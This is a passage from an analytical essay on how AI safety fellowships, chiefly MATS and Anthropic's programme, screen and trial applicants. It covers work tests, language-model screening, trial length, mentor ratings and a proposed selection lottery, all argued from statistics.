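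This null result is weak evidence, though, because the sample was small and already selected. If the true correlation were 0.2, the result would be statistically significant less than half the time. Half of the application score also depends on research skills, which an engineering test may barely measure. The analysis includes a research-skills grade for only 43 of the 87 and doesn't explain how the other 44 got a complete score.

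Unexpectedly, applicants with better mathematics grades were less likely to score above the median on the take-home test (AUC 0.34, interval 0.23 to 0.46). Mathematics probably doesn't make people worse engineers, but applicants with weak engineering skills might have needed strong mathematics to reach the test. MATS also tested seven measures, so one or two odd results aren't surprising.

Megastream relied heavily on the take-home test to filter applicants. The six people who received offers averaged 32 on it, while the 80 rejected after it averaged 22. Most of the burden fell on the applicants, especially those with jobs or children. Together, the applicants spent about 435 hours on the test, or more than 70 for each offer. About 23 of the rejected 80 still got a ranking, presumably from other streams, so failing one demanding test didn't always rule an applicant out elsewhere.

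### Screening by language models

Screening by a language model costs the selector little and takes none of the applicant's time. It is less clear how much the advice is worth. MATS's model recommended nearly everybody, so a recommendation meant almost nothing. Its rejections were more informative, because streams ranked only six of the 803 applicants it advised them against, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*

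If mentors had skipped everyone who got a negative recommendation from the model, they would have had 9% fewer applications to read and lost six of the 257 applicants they ended up ranking. That saves too little time to replace any other filter. If they had read only the applications marked "strong advance", they would have had 77% fewer to read but lost 135 of the 257, more than half of the people they wanted.

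The model also seems to have been more accurate for some streams than for others. It rejected nobody for seven of the 46 streams, and four streams accounted for more than half of all its rejections. The six mistaken rejections all came from three streams. In one of them, led by Jeff Alstott, mentors ranked three of the 11 applicants the model advised against (27%) and 22 of the 152 it recommended (14%). These numbers are small, but a model that is wrong about what a mentor wants will make the same mistake with every similar applicant.

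Models have done somewhat better at scoring interviews. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* reports an average correlation of 0.24 between scores and performance in five organisations, before any corrections, and small differences between groups. Scores meant to measure the same skill had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for scores for different skills. The software may therefore be rating overall impressiveness more than particular skills, as MATS's mentors seem to do. These were general workplace skills, and research taste might be harder for a model to rate.

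Applicants have language models too. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the research-taste test, but if ten of the 55 in the top tier had misused it more carefully, their results would look the same as those of honest applicants.

A live conversation about the applicant's answers would catch some of them, but it would also use up much of the time that the written test had saved the selector.

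### Fellowships as long trials

A prospective employer can learn much more about a candidate by working with them, and a fellowship provides months to do so. Anthropic says that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers, though it doesn't guarantee any.

That figure shows that the fellowship is a serious route to a job, but not how well four months of observation predict later work, because Anthropic hasn't published how the people it hired compare with those it didn't. A trial also can't replace initial screening. Anthropic's applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion before the trial begins, so a strong researcher who looks weak on paper may never reach the stage that would suit her best.

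Trials are expensive, too. At $3,850 a week, a fellow receives about $67,000 over four months, and a computing budget of around $15,000 a month adds $60,000. If 40% of fellows get offers, each offer costs roughly $317,000 before counting mentors' time. Anthropic gets research for this money as well as information about candidates, which makes the price easier to justify. A fellow who leaves a permanent job risks being among the 60% who don't get an offer, a risk that people with savings can take more easily.

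Employers who spoke to MATS Research wanted trials to be both longer and shorter. Some found three months too short to judge independence. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would produce little research but let them see four to five times as many candidates. (Three four-week trials fit into twelve weeks, so the rest of the increase would have to come from supervising more people at once.)

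Suppose an employer can hire ten people and has room to try out either 30 candidates for twelve weeks or 90 for four. If ratings after twelve weeks correlate at 0.8 with later work, and luck averages out over time, ratings after four weeks would correlate at about 0.61.

| | Twelve weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| People tried | 30 | 90 |
| People hired | 10 | 10 |
| Hires' average trial rating, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.09 | 1.70 |
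| Correlation between rating and later work | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Hires' average later work, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.87 | 1.04 |

The shorter trial is better here because the employer can be choosier. But it would be worse if its correlation with later work fell below about 0.51, which could easily happen if the employer cares mainly about independence. In four weeks, a fellow may never face an ambiguous result while her mentor is away. Watching more people for four weeks doesn't help if independence usually doesn't show until the third month.

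The example also assumes that the extra 60 people are as good as the first 30, which would be unreasonable if programmes could already identify the best 30 from their applications. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* suggests they mostly can't, and calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". Programmes have more reason to try more people briefly when they are worse at judging applications.

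However, four-week trials would be hard on applicants. Eighty of the 90 would leave without a job and with little research to show for it, and an applicant who already has a job might use a year's holiday on one trial.

### Evaluations that travel with the fellow

A long trial is less wasteful if other employers can use what the mentor learned, so some employers want mentors to write structured evaluations for departing fellows. Writing one would take perhaps an hour, and a fellow whom one employer turned down wouldn't have to start again with the next.

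Mentors' ratings are difficult to keep reliable. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, 25% to 35% of fellows in earlier cohorts received average ratings of 8 or more out of 10. Mentors gave those ratings for MATS's own use. If employers saw them too, mentors who like their fellows would be tempted to raise the marks, and fellows with unusually strict mentors would be at a disadvantage. A programme could reduce both problems by showing employers each mentor's past ratings, so that they could recognise a 7 as high praise from a mentor who rarely gives more.

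### Whether a fellowship becomes the next credential

A completed fellowship is already a credential. The objection is that employers might come to treat it like a degree, giving more weight to the program's name than to what the fellow did there.

MATS asked the 123 alumni in its voluntary 2025 survey how the programme had helped them. The list of benefits does not match MATS's summary of it.

| Benefit | Times cited |
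|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first in the list of benefits that MATS alumni named, narrowly ahead of a stronger résumé. MATS's summary says that connections and a stronger résumé dominated and that alumni named skills less often, which is right only if the résumé, connections and references are grouped together, with 75 mentions between them. Some alumni may have cited all three, so this doesn't mean that 75 people valued the credential more than the training. MATS also reported that an earlier group of fellows, from winter 2023–24, rated the depth of their technical skills about 1.5 points higher out of ten after the programme. Alumni apparently got both training and a credential, but a survey of volunteers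 can't show which led to their jobs.

The benefits also differ in what an employer can learn from them. A mentor's reference describes what the fellow did, while the line on her résumé mostly shows that MATS admitted her. That line is the same whether her mentor rated her 9 out of 10 or 5. An employer who looks only at the résumé misses the information that makes a trial better than a degree.

This would be especially unfair to people who narrowly missed a place. If fine distinctions near the top are largely guesswork, some of the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list were as good as those who got in, and every employer who later prefers a former fellow relies on MATS's guess. A fellowship is still easier to open to outsiders than a doctorate, because it takes months instead of years and pays a stipend, but only as long as people without earlier credentials can get in.

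### How to compare filters fairly

Most studies of these filters are limited by having no data on how the rejected applicants would have done. The 14 people MATS admitted for their coding-test results can't provide it, because MATS didn't choose them at random, and MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* has no evidence about how the 892 people MATS turned away would have performed.

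A programme could learn much more by admitting some borderline applicants by lottery. Suppose it wants to compare a filter based on credentials with a work test, so every applicant submits a CV and takes the test. Only applicants who do well on one and badly on the other help to choose between the filters, because both filters would treat everyone else the same way.

The programme could fill 90 places as usual and draw lots for the other 30. Fifteen would go to people with strong credentials who narrowly failed the test, and 15 to people without credentials who narrowly passed it. Mentors could veto anyone they thought incapable of the project, but only before the draw, so that the veto affected winners and losers alike. After the draw, mentors wouldn't see the scores or know who had come in by lottery, since they might otherwise give those fellows less attention. Experienced researchers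 who had never met the fellows would grade their anonymised work at the end of the programme and again two years later.

The programme would need about 63 fellows in each group, or a little over four rounds, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 in each, which is nearly 12 rounds for one programme, or three if four similar programmes pooled their results.

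The lottery would also help settle the argument about credentials, because its losers are a fair comparison group for its winners. If the programme followed both groups for two years and asked them for samples of their research, it could see what the fellowship itself had added. If winners got many more job offers but did no better research, employers were probably influenced by the fellowship's name.

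The results would apply only to people near the line. To learn about applicants further down, the programme could give each of them a small, known chance of a place, perhaps one in a hundred, and weight the few who got in more heavily in the analysis. With 1,000 such applicants, that would use about ten places a round, and some mentors would spend twelve weeks with a fellow who struggled.
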